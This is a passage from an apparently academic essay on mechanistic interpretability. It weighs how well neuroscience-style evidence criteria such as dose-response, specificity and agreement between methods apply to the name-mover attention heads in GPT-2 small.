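| Experimental manipulation | 1 | Automatic, because any head can be changed |
| Reversibility | ½ | Automatic, because the change can be undone |
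| Dose and response | 1 | Partial |
| Specificity | 1 | Partial |
| Agreement between methods | 1 | Mixed |

Any head in the model can get the first 3½ points, whether or not it has anything to do with names. A high total would therefore be misleading for a network, and only the last three criteria are informative. The first 3½ points are more useful in brain research, where they are hard to get and so distinguish strong methods from weak ones.

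Ahmad and colleagues varied a signal in this circuit by degrees. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach changed their contribution linearly, and all seven worked against the signal. This is a dose-response relation between parts of the circuit, but it isn't direct evidence that the name movers copy names. Specificity is also uncertain, because one head in the circuit has a more general function: it lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. A fuller test would ablate the name movers and measure performance on many unrelated tasks.

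The two views differ most on agreement between methods. Denoising ranks head 9.6, one of the name movers, near the top of the model's heads, while noising ranks it near the bottom. *The Neuroscience Lens* warns that a circuit may be an artifact if the methods for finding it disagree. Here the interaction effect accounts for the gap, so it would be wrong to conclude that the circuit is an artifact. The criterion is useful for exposing the disagreement, but researchers can't apply it as they would in a brain, where they usually couldn't calculate its cause.

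On the other view, the real unit is the whole group of heads that can copy the name, including the backups. The rank of any one head would then matter less, which could help explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm a model uses can stay fairly stable across training and model sizes while the heads that carry it out change. But if researchers may add each newly discovered backup to the group, no experiment can count against the claim. They would need to define the group in advance and then test it on new prompts and in other models.

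Testing other models also helps researchers avoid mistaking the peculiarities of one network for a general mechanism. The brain-mapping scale leaves out reproducibility because researchers can check it with any method, and animal experiments usually involve several individuals anyway. By contrast, thousands of results about GPT-2 small come from a single trained network. Sharing this model makes interpretability research easy to replicate, but it also makes it easy to overgeneralise. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), an automated audit of a toy explanation of the circuit for this task found evidence of both sufficiency and necessity, but no check across different random starting points for training.
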